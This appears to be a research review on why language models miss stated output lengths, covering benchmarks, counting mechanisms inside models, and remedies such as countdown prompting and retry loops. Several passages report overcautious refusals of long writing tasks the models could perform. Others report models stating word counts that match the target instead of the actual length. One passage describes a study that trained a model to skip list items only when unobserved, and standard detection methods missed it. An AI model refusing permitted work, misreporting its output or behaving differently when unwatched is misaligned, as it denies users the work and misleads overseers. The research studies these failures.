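Models also missed exact targets of this size. At 16,384 words, the best of the 16 models in this part of the study, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 26.9, and its average error was equivalent to about 11,000 words. When asked for 32,768 words, it wrote about 9,500. Like GPT-4o, it seems to have had a usual maximum length, though its maximum was several times higher than GPT-4o's.

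All these results come from one answer per prompt. He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On Stable Long-Form Generation*, ran each request five times to see how much the length varied. Their benchmark, VOLTBench, asks for texts with a set number of sections, from five to 500, and a minimum number of words in each. The texts include stories, diaries, and collections of computer functions or formulas. The study tested older models, such as GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1.

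One task was to write a story in 100 sections, with a total target of about 20,000 words, judging from the scores. GPT-4o mini wrote 959 words on average, DeepSeek-R1 1,198 and DeepSeek-V3 1,854. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 176 words in two sections. LongWriter-8B, a version of Llama 3.1 with extra training on long texts, did best among the unmodified models, with an average of 6,320 words. Its standard deviation was 2,866 words, so one run could easily be twice as long as another.

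Across the benchmark, models failed about half the requests for up to 50 sections and every request for more than 50. He and colleagues describe two common failures. Some models stopped early, for instance after ten sections out of 40, sometimes with a closing remark such as "I hope these sections are helpful." Others wrote the first few sections in order and then jumped to the last one. A reader who checks only that a document has a beginning and an end would miss the second failure.

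The hardest version required 500 sections, 100 of which had to meet specific conditions, such as starting with a given letter, containing a keyword or following a theme. No model delivered more than 40 of the 100. Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 produced fewer correct sections than they did when asked for 200 sections in total.

A section can be missing from the 40 because the model never wrote it or because the model wrote it but ignored the condition, so the figure doesn't measure length alone. The longest tasks also require about 100,000 words, more than many of these models can produce in a single answer. The 100-section story is better evidence about stopping, since answers of around 1,000 words are far below that limit.

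### What models report about their own length

To test whether models can accurately report the length of their answers, Zhang and colleagues asked them to end each answer with its actual word count, "rather than the instructed target". The reported counts were consistently closer to the target than the actual counts were. The most extreme case was GLM-4-9B-Chat, which reported counts that matched the target even when the actual length did not. A word count at the end of an answer is therefore almost useless for warning users that the answer is too short.

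The reports from o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and both versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet were more accurate than most, although Gemini's were consistently too low. These models also tended to score well on the main test. That fits the idea that a model misses a length because it can't accurately estimate how much it has written, but stronger models may also just be better at both tasks.

A second experiment asked the models to insert a marker after every 100 words. Most kept the intervals close to 100 words at short and moderate target lengths. At longer targets some became erratic, with Qwen2.5-7B's intervals ranging from 50 to 800 words. OpenAI's o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in reasoning mode stayed accurate throughout. Many models could evidently keep a rough local count, at least for a while, even if the totals they reported were unreliable.

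Reasoning mode lets a model write a draft, count its words and revise it before answering. Zhang and colleagues published some of these drafts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For a story of exactly 16 words, the model used 466 words of reasoning, in which it numbered the words of several versions, rejected two because it counted 15, and finished with a sentence that does have 16.

The same approach worked less well at 1,024 words, where the reasoning ran to 5,910 words. The model stopped numbering individual words and estimated each sentence's length instead. It counted ten words in the nine-word sentence "It looked like the perfect day for the beach" and 19 in a sentence of 20. Small mistakes like these add up over a long text, but the model's final count was exactly 1,024.

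### Inability or a habit of stopping

If a model gives a short answer but writes the full length after a change in the wording or the settings, the short answer wasn't due to inability. Several of the studies allow this comparison.

Refusals are the most visible way that models miss a stated length. Zhang and colleagues counted two kinds of answers they call "lazy" in response to requests for an exact length. A direct refusal has fewer than 100 words and contains a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "exceeds the capacity". A partial attempt contains a similar phrase but is longer, and often includes an outline or an opening chapter. In one answer, GPT-4o refused to write a script of 8,192 words because it was "beyond the practical scope of this platform", and offered to write a shorter scene.

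Models almost never refused or delivered only part of the text when asked for up to 1,024 words, and most still rarely did so at 4,096. At 8,192 words, refusals and partial texts made up more than 10% of answers on average, and close to half for o1-mini and o3-mini. Most of o3-mini's were direct refusals, while o1-mini more often delivered part of the text. The Llama models had the fewest refusals and partial texts.

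These rates are approximate because they depend on a search for set phrases. The search would wrongly flag a long story in which one character tells another "I'm sorry", and it misses answers that stop early without comment. Such answers must have been common, because 15 of the 26 models averaged no more than 4,096 words when the target was 8,192, and refusals in a tenth of the answers can't account for a shortfall that large.

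When asked for exactly 8,192 words, o3-mini had an average error of 66%, but when asked for at least 8,192 words, its average shortfall was only 12%. The model could clearly write texts of about this length, so a technical limit did not cause its refusals. Zhang and colleagues suspect a side effect of safety training that teaches models to decline some requests. They also found refusals in a model without such training, so this can't be the whole explanation. The word "exactly" may also have made the difference, because a model that can't reliably hit 8,192 words has some reason to decline.

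*Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (Ma and Liu, 2025) compared models' answers to three requests with and without an extra instruction to be as exhaustive as possible. The requests were for an answer to a multi-part question about quantum mechanics, a list of at least eight problems in making AI systems follow human values, and a 1,000-word essay on climate change. For the essay, GPT-4o wrote 326 words without the extra instruction and 988 with it. A DeepSeek model wrote 130 words without it and 712 with it.

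GPT-4o could therefore write the essay at close to full length, but by default it did not. Its tendency to write short answers may also explain some omissions. In its ordinary answers, it covered three of the five quantum topics and gave five of the eight list items, then ended as if the answer were complete. The three answers were 313, 299 and 326 words long, so the model seems to have had a default length of about 300 words and to have fitted in as much of each request as it could.

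However, the study used only three requests and two models. The exhaustive version also used a higher temperature, so the instruction may not account for all of the improvement. The instruction also did not lengthen the list, which went from 299 words to 269.

LIFEBench reports much smaller misses for GPT-4o at this length, averaging 12% over hundreds of tasks with a target of exactly 1,024 words. Zhang and colleagues told the model that the text "must be equal to" the target, which is harder to read as a loose suggestion than "a 1,000-word analysis". The 326-word essay is best treated as a possible result rather than GPT-4o's normal behavior.

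He and colleagues prevented early stopping more directly with GLoBo, a method that changes the probabilities from which the software picks each token. Until the last section has begun, GLoBo sets the probability of the end token to zero and blocks closing phrases such as "I hope these". When a section reaches its target length, the method waits for a natural break and then sharply raises the probability of the next section's title.

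With GLoBo, the small model Qwen2.5-7B wrote an average of 15,651 words for the 100-section story, about 35 times the 445 words it wrote without it. The study's headline figure, a 148% increase, therefore appears to be relative to LongWriter-8B. A judge model gave the content the same average score, 86.7%, with and without GLoBo. Qwen2.5-7B could evidently have kept writing acceptable text without GLoBo, but it stopped early.

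GLoBo counts the tokens in each section, tracks which section comes next and supplies its title. In a normal request, the model has to keep track of how much it has written as well as produce enough text. The experiment shows that Qwen2.5-7B could produce enough text, but it doesn't test whether the model could keep track of 100 sections or how much it had written.

There is good evidence that the second ability is often weak. A preference for short answers can't explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 50% too much when the target was 1,024 words, or why models skipped from an early section to the last one. It also probably doesn't explain why ChatGPT wrote five words instead of six in 2023. These errors suggest that the model lost count. A habit of stopping is the better explanation when answers level off at about 1,200 words whatever the target.

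Repeating a request can help show whether a model misses the length because of a fixed habit or a loss of control. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's five attempts at the 100-section story were almost identical in length, averaging 176 words with a standard deviation of about three. A model probably wouldn't lose its place at the same point every time, so a fixed habit is more likely. LongWriter-8B's wide variation looks more like a loss of control. But He and colleagues warn that a model can appear stable on a long task simply because it always stops at around 900 words.

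A model may also stop early only in certain situations. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, trained a small model to skip some of the items in a list only when its instructions indicated that nobody would review the answer. Ten standard methods of provoking hidden behavior failed to distinguish this model from a normal one.

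When Kane and colleagues retrained a fraction of each model's parameters on examples of unfinished lists, the model with the hidden habit learned to leave lists unfinished faster than the other model. The difference was clearest when they retrained between 10% and 50% of the parameters, more than most of the other hidden habits in the study required. Because they created the habit themselves, their result is not evidence that commercial models have one like it. But it does mean that a model can pass a completeness test and still leave lists unfinished in a situation the test did not include.

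## Why do models lose count of what they write?

To stop at the right word, a model has to compare the requested length with how much it has written. Researchers have recently traced this comparison inside a few models. It controls the length of short sentences well, but it is approximate. Other experiments show that models cannot count exactly beyond a certain number of items, and that some miscount much shorter lists.

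These studies look inside a model, which is a stack of layers. At every layer, the model holds a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward block then transforms each token's activations separately. The model computes the probabilities for the next token from the last layer's activations.

### Counting down to a target

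In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) asked Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to write sentences with a set number of words and a set last word, such as a 10-word sentence ending in "telescope". When asked for up to 10 words, the model almost always wrote exactly the right number. Its errors grew slowly as the requested length increased, and for 24-word requests the median error was still under four words.

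To find where the model stores the target length, the researchers swapped activations between prompts. For example, one prompt might ask for a ten-word sentence ending in "telescope" and another for a six-word sentence ending in the same word, and the model might start both sentences with the same five words. The researchers cut off the ten-word sentence after those five words. At one token of its prompt, they replaced the activations with those from the six-word prompt, then checked whether "telescope" had become a likely next word. If it had, the new activations were enough to make the model end the sentence at six words instead of ten.

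The swap worked at the token "-word", which comes just after the number in the request, from about layer 4 of the model's 80. This suggests that the early layers copy the target from the number to that token. After layer 18, the same swap had almost no effect, so the model must have copied the target to the tokens of the sentence by then.

Only attention heads can carry information between tokens, so Dunefsky and colleagues looked for heads in layer 18 that drew on "-word" while the model was writing. Three had outputs clearly above zero. Head 28 is most active fairly early in the sentence, head 24 becomes active around the middle, and head 30 peaks at the end. Their combined output rises smoothly and is highest just before the target length, whether the target is short or long, so they call them countdown heads.

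An attention head computes a "query" from the current token and a "key" from each earlier token, and takes most of its information from the tokens whose keys best match the query. In the countdown heads, the query reflects the current position and the key reflects the target length. The queries for different positions lie along one curve, and the keys for different lengths lie along another. The curves are aligned so that the query for position 10, for example, best matches the key for length 10, at least in two of the three heads. Neighboring lengths also match fairly well, so the signal is better at indicating that the end is close than at giving an exact number.

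The swap is strong evidence about where the target is, because changing those activations changed where the sentence ended. The evidence for the three heads is weaker, because the researchers picked them by the size of their outputs and did not switch them off to see whether the model then missed its target.

The same heads also respond to lengths that the prompt never states. After two random strings of 40 characters, the model predicts that a third will be about as long. When Dunefsky and colleagues replaced the activations at the ends of the first two strings with activations from prompts with shorter strings, the model predicted that the third would end near the shorter length. They also searched ordinary text for places where the heads' output resembled their output near the end of a sentence. They found such places near the ends of tweets, DNA sequences and table cells, and throughout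 a haiku. They picked these examples by hand, so the examples show that the mechanism has several uses but not how common each use is.

### Line widths and other signs of length

Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, uses the same kind of matching to decide where to break lines. Source code, old emails and court rulings often have a fixed line width, so a model predicting such text has to predict the line breaks too. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted the breaks correctly with high probability at every width.

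Tokens vary in length, so the model has to estimate how many characters the current line contains. Its first layer starts from the number of tokens and an average length of about four characters, then corrects for longer or shorter tokens. Attention heads compare this estimate with the width of earlier lines. One head alone gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters remaining, so the heads work in sets of about three, with each head most sensitive at a different distance from the edge of the line. The model then compares the remaining space with the length of the word it is about to write, and breaks the line if the word does not fit.

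To test this account, Gurnee and colleagues took a line of 42 characters and edited the part of the model's activations that represents the count, substituting the average for other counts. This changed whether the model broke the line.

The count is approximate here too. The researchers trained a probe, a simple formula that estimates a quantity from the model's activations, and its character counts were typically off by about five. The model's representation also becomes coarser as the count rises, so it separates 20 from 25 better than 120 from 125. This is precise enough for wrapping most lines, but not for a product description that must fit a 160-character field.

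The same arrangement of curves appears in models from two companies, which suggests that it is a common solution. The studies are not fully independent, though, because Gurnee and Ameisen worked on both.

Earlier work had found signs that other models represent the length of their output. In *Length Representations in Large Language Models*, Moon, Choi and colleagues (2025) had Llama, Phi-3 and Qwen-2.5 models shorten sentences, then trained a small network to predict from the activations how many tokens the model had written so far. The attention outputs of the second layer gave the best predictions, and for Llama-2-7B they accounted for 95% to 99% of the variation in token count.

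A model needs its position in the text for many purposes, so this result alone does not show that it uses position to control length. To test whether it does, Moon and colleagues multiplied the most informative activations by different numbers. Negative numbers produced longer summaries, and positive numbers produced shorter ones. This worked most consistently when the prompt gave detailed lengths. With less specific prompts, the researchers could lengthen the summaries but not shorten them.

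In most conversations, nobody sets a length target. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) tested whether a probe could still predict how many tokens a model had left to write. For Llama-3.1-8B answering school mathematics problems, the average error was 37 tokens, compared with 70 for the best constant guess. Before the model wrote its first token, a probe predicted the total length with an average error of 42 tokens, compared with 59 for a constant guess.

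The answers averaged 227 tokens, so an error of 37 is far too large for meeting an exact limit. The probe could still be useful for changing length. When the researchers shifted the activations one way along the probe's direction, the average answer shrank to 155 tokens, and when they shifted them the other way, it grew to 283. Merzouk and colleagues point out that this does not show that the model normally uses the estimate. They also did not test whether shifting the activations in a random direction had a similar effect.

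### Where exact counting stops

Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, measured how far models can count. The Stanford researchers gave models strings of identical items, such as the letter "a" repeated with commas in between, and asked how many items there were. They tested strings in ascending order of length and accepted only the exact number. A model's counting capacity is the length up to which it gives the exact count more often than not.

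Across 205 models, the median counting capacity was 50 and the highest was 627. Claude Fable 5, a leading model of 2026, reached 317. The median grew only 1.6-fold over the years in which the models came out, while their context windows grew about 80-fold. The models could not use tools, so these figures do not apply to an assistant that counts by running a program.

Models make only occasional errors up to their counting capacity, then fail abruptly. Accuracy falls from above 80% to below 20% over a range about a tenth as long as the capacity, or about five items for a model that can count to 50.

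The wrong answers also follow patterns. Many are round numbers, and others differ from the true count by exactly 100. Of the 47 wrong answers that Gemini 3.7 Flash gave beyond its capacity, 32 were exactly 100 too low. The same kind of error was common when Dai and Fan asked for the number in words, so writing the digits does not cause it.

Counting capacity also depends on the symbols used. One frontier model could count 89 letters separated by commas but only 19 separated by section signs (§). The ranking of models stayed much the same across 11 such variations, so the test does measure a property of the model. But results for the same model can differ by 20% to 30% between runs, so small differences between models mean little.

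Reasoning mode did not help the typical model. Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning on and off, and the median change in capacity was zero, although the median model used 224 times as many tokens with reasoning on. The effect varied widely between models. Among six open models they studied more closely, reasoning raised capacity by 64% in one and 113% in another, but lowered it by 40% in a third.

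Dai and Fan argue that notes help little when all the items look the same. A model can write "30 so far", but nothing in the string marks the thirtieth item, so the model cannot find its place again. It could try to copy the string and number each item, but it would still have to keep its place in the original. When the researchers asked two models simply to copy the string, both made mistakes after a few hundred items. Both lost count earlier than that, so copying errors cannot be the whole explanation.

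Reasoning helped much more in a task where a model had to track objects as they changed places. Each move is a distinct piece of text that the model can find again. With reasoning on, 12 of 13 models could follow longer histories, and the median improvement was 4.6-fold.

### Is the count missing or unexpressed?

A model might give a wrong number because it never worked out the count, or because it has the count internally but fails to write it. In the first case, the model needs a better way of counting, but in the second, changing how it produces its answer might be enough.

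The best evidence that models can hold a correct count without reporting it comes from short lists. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) gave seven open models lists of 3 to 15 different words and asked only for the number of items. On lists of common words, the models were right 30% to 86% of the time. The researchers then trained probes to read the count from each model's activations just before it answered. When a model was wrong, the probe still recovered the true count 85% to 96% of the time, compared with about 7% for probes trained on shuffled labels.

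The results for Qwen 2.5 32B show how large the gap can be:

| Words in the list | Model right | Probe right |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 65% | 98% |
| 10 | 100% | 93% |
| 11 | 5% | 85% |
| 12 | 75% | 75% |
| 13 | 25% | 85% |
| 14 | 85% | 88% |
| 15 | 0% | 93% |

For the longer lists, this model strongly favored even numbers. It usually answered 12 when there were 11 words, and often 14 when there were 15. On the same lists, Llama 3.1 70B nearly always answered too low, and OLMo 2 32B tended to give a few middling numbers. Ait Hou and colleagues take this as evidence that the models' preferences for certain answers override a count that is still available.

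Two papers from May 2026 propose ways a model could count correctly but still give the wrong answer. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) asked five small models to count ten repetitions of "apple". Llama-3.2-3B answered 14, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 8, and the two larger Qwen models answered correctly. Probes could read the count from the internal representations of all five models, including the three that answered incorrectly.

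Venkatesh then checked which number each model would have given if it had stopped at an earlier layer. In Llama-3.2-3B, the leading number was 10, the right answer, at layers 24 and 25, but a feed-forward block at layer 26 changed it to 14. Llama-3.2-1B is a less clear example of a late step overwriting the right answer. A block changed its leading number from 12 to 8, both wrong, even though a probe could read the right number. Switching off the block changed the model's answer, which shows that the block helped cause the error but not that the model would have been right without it.

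Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, traces the problem to the model's final step, which scores each token in the vocabulary by how closely the model's activations match a list of numbers for that token. Garcia found that the activations that encode a count are almost at right angles to the lists for the digits, so a change in the count barely changes the digits' scores. This suggests that training never connected the count to the digits, because unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually almost at right angles to each other.

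Garcia tried two repairs on Qwen3-8B. Retraining only the output weights for nine digits raised accuracy from 14% to 61% when the model had to choose among the digits, but when it could write any token, accuracy fell from 7% to 0%. Training a small addition to the attention layers raised accuracy in ordinary writing to 83%. The misaligned digits are therefore only part of the problem, since the count also has to reach the place where the model writes its answer.

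Garcia's probes read the count from an average over the words that named the animals to be counted, but the model writes its answer from the last token of the prompt. The average also gave the probes an advantage, because Garcia's program had already picked out those words.

Models that process video show a similar gap. *RepProbe* (2026) reports that a probe on Cosmos-Reason2 counted to within one of the true number 92% of the time on synthetic clips with few repetitions. The model's own answers were that close only 54% of the time.

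However, a successful probe does not prove that a model has counted anything. Every word in Venkatesh's lists was one token, as was nearly every word in Ait Hou and colleagues' lists of common words. Longer lists therefore meant longer prompts, so a probe could have done well by detecting prompt length.

Dai and Fan mixed the items to be counted with other items, to separate the count from the total length. The activations of their six open models encoded the two separately, so these models do represent a count. But a probe gave the exact count more often than the model itself in only three of the six, a weaker result than the figures from short lists of common words would suggest.

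Dai and Fan also tested whether the models use the count that a probe can read. Changing the count at the last token of the prompt had almost no effect on the answer in any of the six models, but changing it at every item's position, from the middle layers onwards, shifted the answer in three. Those three models seem to read the count from the items themselves, so a change at the last token comes too late.

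Beyond a model's capacity, the exact count seems to be missing. Dai and Fan applied probes trained on shorter strings to longer ones. In the early layers, the estimate still rose with the true count, but more slowly than it had for shorter strings. In the last layer, it fell as the true count rose. They could not read the exact count from any layer they examined. A better probe might find it, since probes often fail on lengths they weren't trained on. In the list-counting study, for example, a probe trained on lists of up to 10 words estimated about 10 for every list of 11 to 15.

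The two sides of the dispute are therefore largely describing outputs of different lengths. With about 15 items or fewer, models often have a usable count but fail to express it. With more items than they can count, they have at most a rough estimate.

### Tokens and diluted attention

The evidence suggests that tokens are not the main cause of miscounting, although they are the popular explanation. Ait Hou and colleagues tested whether items made of more tokens are harder to count, using random strings such as "7nyh5", which had about four times as many tokens per item as common words. All seven models counted the strings more accurately than the words, by 7 to 24 percentage points. The strings are easier to tell apart, which may have helped, but the extra tokens did not make the task harder. Three of five models also miscounted Venkatesh's lists, in which each word was exactly one token.

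Tokens probably matter more when a model is counting units smaller than a token, such as letters. Even then, a model can keep a rough count, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does when it estimates the length of a line in characters.

Another explanation is that attention becomes diluted. An attention head takes a weighted average of earlier tokens, and the weights add up to one, so each token's share shrinks as the list grows. Shaffy, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm*, worked out what this means for a model with a single attention layer that counts the spaces in a text. In the simplest case, a text with $n$ spaces puts the model's internal state at the point

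$$\lambda_n=\frac{n}{n+\gamma}$$

on a line from 0 to 1. The constant $\gamma$ depends on the model's parameters. If $\gamma$ is 10, the first space moves the state by 0.091, but the fifty-first moves it by only 0.0027. To turn these points into a count, the model multiplies by a fixed number and rounds, which works only if the steps are nearly equal. A larger $\gamma$ makes them more equal but also smaller, so the model has to magnify them more. Counting correctly up to $L$ items requires a $\gamma$ of the order of $L^2$, which means that a model with fixed parameters eventually runs out of range.

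The proof covers a much simpler system than a chat model, which has dozens of attention layers with feed-forward blocks between them. Shaffy and colleagues also show that the parameters no longer have to grow with $L$ if the model has a separate output for every possible count, although the model then has to store more parameters and the margins between neighboring counts shrink.

Diluted attention does not fit the errors on short lists. Qwen 2.5 32B was right 85% of the time on 14 words but 5% of the time on 11, whereas dilution should make longer lists harder. Venkatesh reports that attention did not collapse onto a few of the ten words, and that it was spread about equally in models that counted correctly and models that did not. This rules out a collapse, but ten words are too few to test dilution, in which attention is spread too thinly.

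For long lists, dilution is more plausible. Dai and Fan found that the internal estimate rises more slowly past a model's capacity, as one would expect if neighboring counts were crowding together. The abrupt failure is also compatible with gradual crowding, because rounding removes errors of less than one half. But crowding should produce answers scattered around the true count, and it does not explain why Gemini 3.7 Flash was so often off by exactly 100. Dilution is probably one part of the explanation.

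### From counting tests to real writing

In all the counting tests, the model has to give a number, but a model writing to a length has to stop at the right point. It may be able to do one without the other. The countdown heads in Llama affect when the sentence ends without the model writing a number, so the misalignment Garcia found between counts and digits does not necessarily affect them. Conversely, the word counts models reported in LIFEBench, which were skewed towards the requested length, are weak evidence of whether the model was tracking its length as it wrote.

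Dai and Fan measured a median counting capacity of 50, so a model that writes four sentences when asked for three is far below that limit. But the figure may overstate how well models count sentences in ordinary writing, where the ends of sentences are scattered among other words. When Dai and Fan scattered the items to be counted among others, the six open models they tested gave the right count only 10% to 48% of the time, even for numbers they could easily handle in a string of identical items. These models had to answer without reasoning first.

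A model writing to a set length or number of items also has to choose words while keeping count. Dai and Fan tested how well two models could count while doing another task. Claude Sonnet 5's counting capacity fell to 67% of normal when it also had to follow a chain of references. Gemini 3.7 Flash's fell to 81% when it had to apply a rule to a grid, but a simpler task of the same length reduced it to 91%, and the difference between the two could be due to chance. The other tasks had little effect beyond that of the text they added. These results are weak evidence that composing text uses up the ability to count, and neither model was counting its own output.

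The most important difference makes counting easier in real writing. Sentences differ from one another, so a model can number them and find its place again. When three models in Ait Hou and colleagues' study had to list the items one by one before giving the total, their accuracy on lists of 10 to 15 words rose to between 97% and 100%. One of them, OLMo 2 32B, had failed on nearly all lists of that length when it answered directly.

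Reasoning without such a procedure was less reliable. A version of Qwen 2.5 32B trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 wrote out its reasoning but was right on only 45% of the lists of common words. Numbering each item seems to help. *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs* (2025) applies the same idea to a model's own writing, with a countdown marker before each word.

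It is not yet clear whether the countdown mechanism applies to long texts. The sentences in the Llama study had a few dozen words at most and always ended in a word the model knew in advance, and the lines in the Claude study had up to 150 characters. If the internal estimate keeps getting coarser with length, a model could easily be hundreds of words off at a target of 1,000, but a different mechanism may take over at that scale. Repeating the swap experiment halfway through a 1,000-word answer, with activations from a 600-word request, would help to settle this. If the model stopped earlier, it would still be using the target at that point. If the swap made no difference, something else would determine when the text ends.

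## What makes models keep to a stated length?

A model that loses track of its length needs a more accurate count than the approximate one it keeps internally. Remedies differ mainly in where that count comes from. The model can write the count into its text, a program can supply it during or after the writing, training can improve the model's own estimate, or a second model can predict how much text remains. A correct count alone doesn't correct a model's tendency to stop early.

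### Writing the count beside each word

Countdown prompting puts the count into the text. In *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs*, Xie and Lee added a set of rules to an ordinary request. The model must write a falling number before each word and stop once it reaches zero, and a program then deletes the numbers. For a seven-word sentence about months, the raw output could look like this:

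> (7) October (6) has (5) more (4) days (3) than (2) September (1) does. (0)

In Xie and Lee's method, the model writes how many words remain before it writes each word. If the request asks for seven words, the model copies the 7 and writes "October". The latest number in the text is now 7, so the next must be 6, whatever the word was. After "than", the latest number is 3, so the model writes 2. Two words remain, so "September does" fits and "September usually does" would not. After the last word, the model writes 0 and stops. It doesn't have to count the words it has written, only subtract one from a number it can look up. Xie and Lee count down one word at a time because larger steps would require the model to count the words in between.

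In one test, GPT-4.1 had to write passages of a specified length, from 1 to 1,000 words, on any topic. With a plain request, 1.9% of the passages had exactly the right length, and the average error was 129 words. With a countdown, 94.2% were exact and the average error was two words.

The study's headline claim is that the countdown raised GPT-4.1's exact compliance from below 30% to above 95% on MT-Bench-LI, a set of varied chat requests with lengths attached. Its detailed results for that test, however, show a rise from 9.7% to 74.9%. The headline figures are closer to the results for one-sentence news summaries of about 20 words, where compliance rose from 30.4% to 96.0%, although another table gives a starting rate of 72.3% for those summaries. The final rate of about 96% on short summaries therefore looks reliable, but the size of the improvement looks uncertain.

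The countdown works less well over long texts. On LIFEBench, whose targets run from 16 to 8,192 words, it raised GPT-4.1's share of answers with the exact length from 4.5% to 39.1%. Of all failures in this test, 87% were one word or character short, usually because a model had joined a number to the word next to it.

The countdown can also lower quality. On MT-Bench-LI, a judge model's average rating of GPT-4.1's answers fell from 4.84 to 4.06 out of 10. When the model first wrote a free draft and then rewrote it with the countdown in the same response, the average rating was 5.33, and 66.9% of the answers were exactly the requested length. This method seems worthwhile for most writing, though it uses even more tokens.

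Some models handle the countdown badly. OpenAI's o4-mini hit the exact length more often on MT-Bench-LI with the countdown (81% of answers, up from 47%), but its average error rose from 3 words to 29 because it sometimes refused or stopped after the first few numbers. Xie and Lee suspect that the countdown resembles an attempt to extract the model's hidden reasoning, which OpenAI trains its models to protect.

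### Supplying the count during writing

A program can count the length instead of the model. In *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) began by testing how well models estimate the length of their own text. Three small open models wrote summaries of 100 to 400 tokens, and the researchers then showed each summary to the model that had written it and asked how long it was. The errors grew as the texts got longer, whether the models were estimating tokens, words or sentences.

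Accuracy in estimating length also correlated with compliance. Llama-3.1-8B estimated words much better than tokens, and it missed word targets by 33 words on average but token targets by 109 tokens. This correlation doesn't establish that the missing count causes the failure. Giving the model a correct count and seeing whether it then complies is a stronger test.

To do this, Xiao and colleagues paused the model at the end of each sentence, inserted the number of tokens, words or sentences so far, and let it continue. The prompt explained what the inserted numbers meant. When asked for summaries of government reports with 5 to 30 sentences, Qwen3-8B gave these results:

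| Method | Exactly the right number of sentences | Average error, in sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 35.6% | 3.83 |
| One worked example | 28.0% | 4.09 |
| MarkerGen | 38.6% | 1.87 |
| Count at each sentence end | 79.5% | 0.57 |
| Count at each sentence end, plus an example | 94.8% | 0.10 |

A worked example made compliance slightly worse on its own but improved it when combined with inserted counts, probably because the example then showed the model how to use them. Xiao and colleagues also tested MarkerGen, an earlier multi-stage method that inserts counts in the middle of sentences, but had to rebuild it because its code was not public. Their version used about five times as many tokens as sentence-end feedback and produced worse text.

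The gain was smaller for word targets of 100 to 400. Qwen3-8B came within ten words of the target in 6% of summaries with a plain request and 47.5% with feedback. The gain was probably smaller because the model gets a count only after each sentence. With a target of 12 sentences, it only has to stop when the count reaches 12. With a target of 200 words and a count of 185, it still has to write a last sentence of about 15 words without a count along the way. The worked example didn't help here either, and lowered the 47.5% to 17.3%.

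The software library NLTK both supplied the sentence counts and scored the results, so a product that checks its answers with a different sentence splitter would have more failures than the table shows.

On the report summaries, the judge model's ratings barely changed. On open questions from ELI5, a collection of questions from Reddit, feedback sometimes led Qwen3-8B to meet the length target with a worse answer. Its average rating fell from 7.83 to 6.78 out of 10 with token targets and from 8.06 to 7.50 with word targets. The drop with sentence targets was negligible. Adding a worked example restored the rating for token targets.

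Xiao and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on its own ELI5 answers, with the count inserted after each sentence. This brought the quality back up, but the share of answers with exactly the requested number of sentences fell to 79%, from 91% with feedback alone. Fine-tuning without the inserted counts gave 19%, compared with 49% before fine-tuning. RULER, an earlier method that adds a special length token during training, got 35% of answers within ten words of the target but lowered the quality rating to 6.70.

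A program can go further and block any token that would break the limit. Grand and colleagues had GPT-4o write a short program for each task to control Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model. For a text of exactly ten characters, for instance, the program tracks the remaining characters and blocks every token that is too long to fit. On a set of hard sentence tasks, including character counts and words in fixed positions, this raised Llama's success rate from 4% to 81%. GPT-4o succeeded on 24% when it wrote the sentences directly, and the reasoning model o1 succeeded on 95%.

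When a program constrains Llama-3.2-1B's output, the sentences often read badly. A judge model rated their coherence at 5.7 out of 10, compared with 9.1 for GPT-4o's sentences and 7.7 for o1's. Llama-3.2-1B scored 9.0 without the constraints, so they caused most of the drop. A program can force a small model to stop at the right character, but the text up to that point may not lead to a natural ending there.

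### Checking the answer and trying again

The simplest remedy is to have software check the finished answer and, if the answer fails, send it back to the model with a description of the error. *UIC-AIHealth4All at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (Arvan, Haeri and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that used this method in a competition on answering patients' questions from their hospital notes in at most 75 words. The system ran on GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and it also checked that each answer cited its sources properly and followed the required format.

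The test set had 47 questions, which the team ran in ten experiments for a total of 470 outputs. The share that met every rule rose as follows:

| After attempt | Test outputs that met all rules |
|---|---|
| 1 | 64.3% |
| 2 | 72.8% |
| 3 | 86.2% |
| 4 | 91.1% |
| 5 | 98.1% |
| Final | 100% |

About 95% of the first-attempt errors were in the word count. If each failed answer led to one more call, full compliance took only about 1.9 calls per output on average.

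The first retry repaired only about a quarter of the failed answers, even though the message named the error and included the previous answer. Attempts at new questions succeeded 64% of the time. The failures were probably concentrated in the harder questions, which somewhat biases the comparison against the retries, but it still suggests that a model needs more than the right word count to shorten a text correctly.

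The prompt caused part of the problem because it asked for 70 to 75 words when the limit was 75, so an answer only a few words over the target range failed. Asking for 60 to 70 words would probably have produced fewer failures, though the answers would have left out some content. The 64.3% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often these models exceed a maximum when the requested range ends below it.

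In a blog post, *A 75-Word Limit Shouldn't Take Five Tries*, Arvan argues that 64.3% is "the real number" because the final 100% measures the software around the model. That is right for judging how well a model follows instructions, but the final rate is the relevant one for patients, since they read only the final answer.

Arvan's other complaint is harder to answer, because the loop corrected only what a program could check. On 20 development questions, the system's answers averaged 72.7 words and the clinicians' averaged 73.5, but the system's were about three school grades harder to read.

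A slower version wrote an unrestricted answer, rewrote it in a clinician's style and then enforced the limit. It closed just under half the gap in reading level but took 9.5 times as long.

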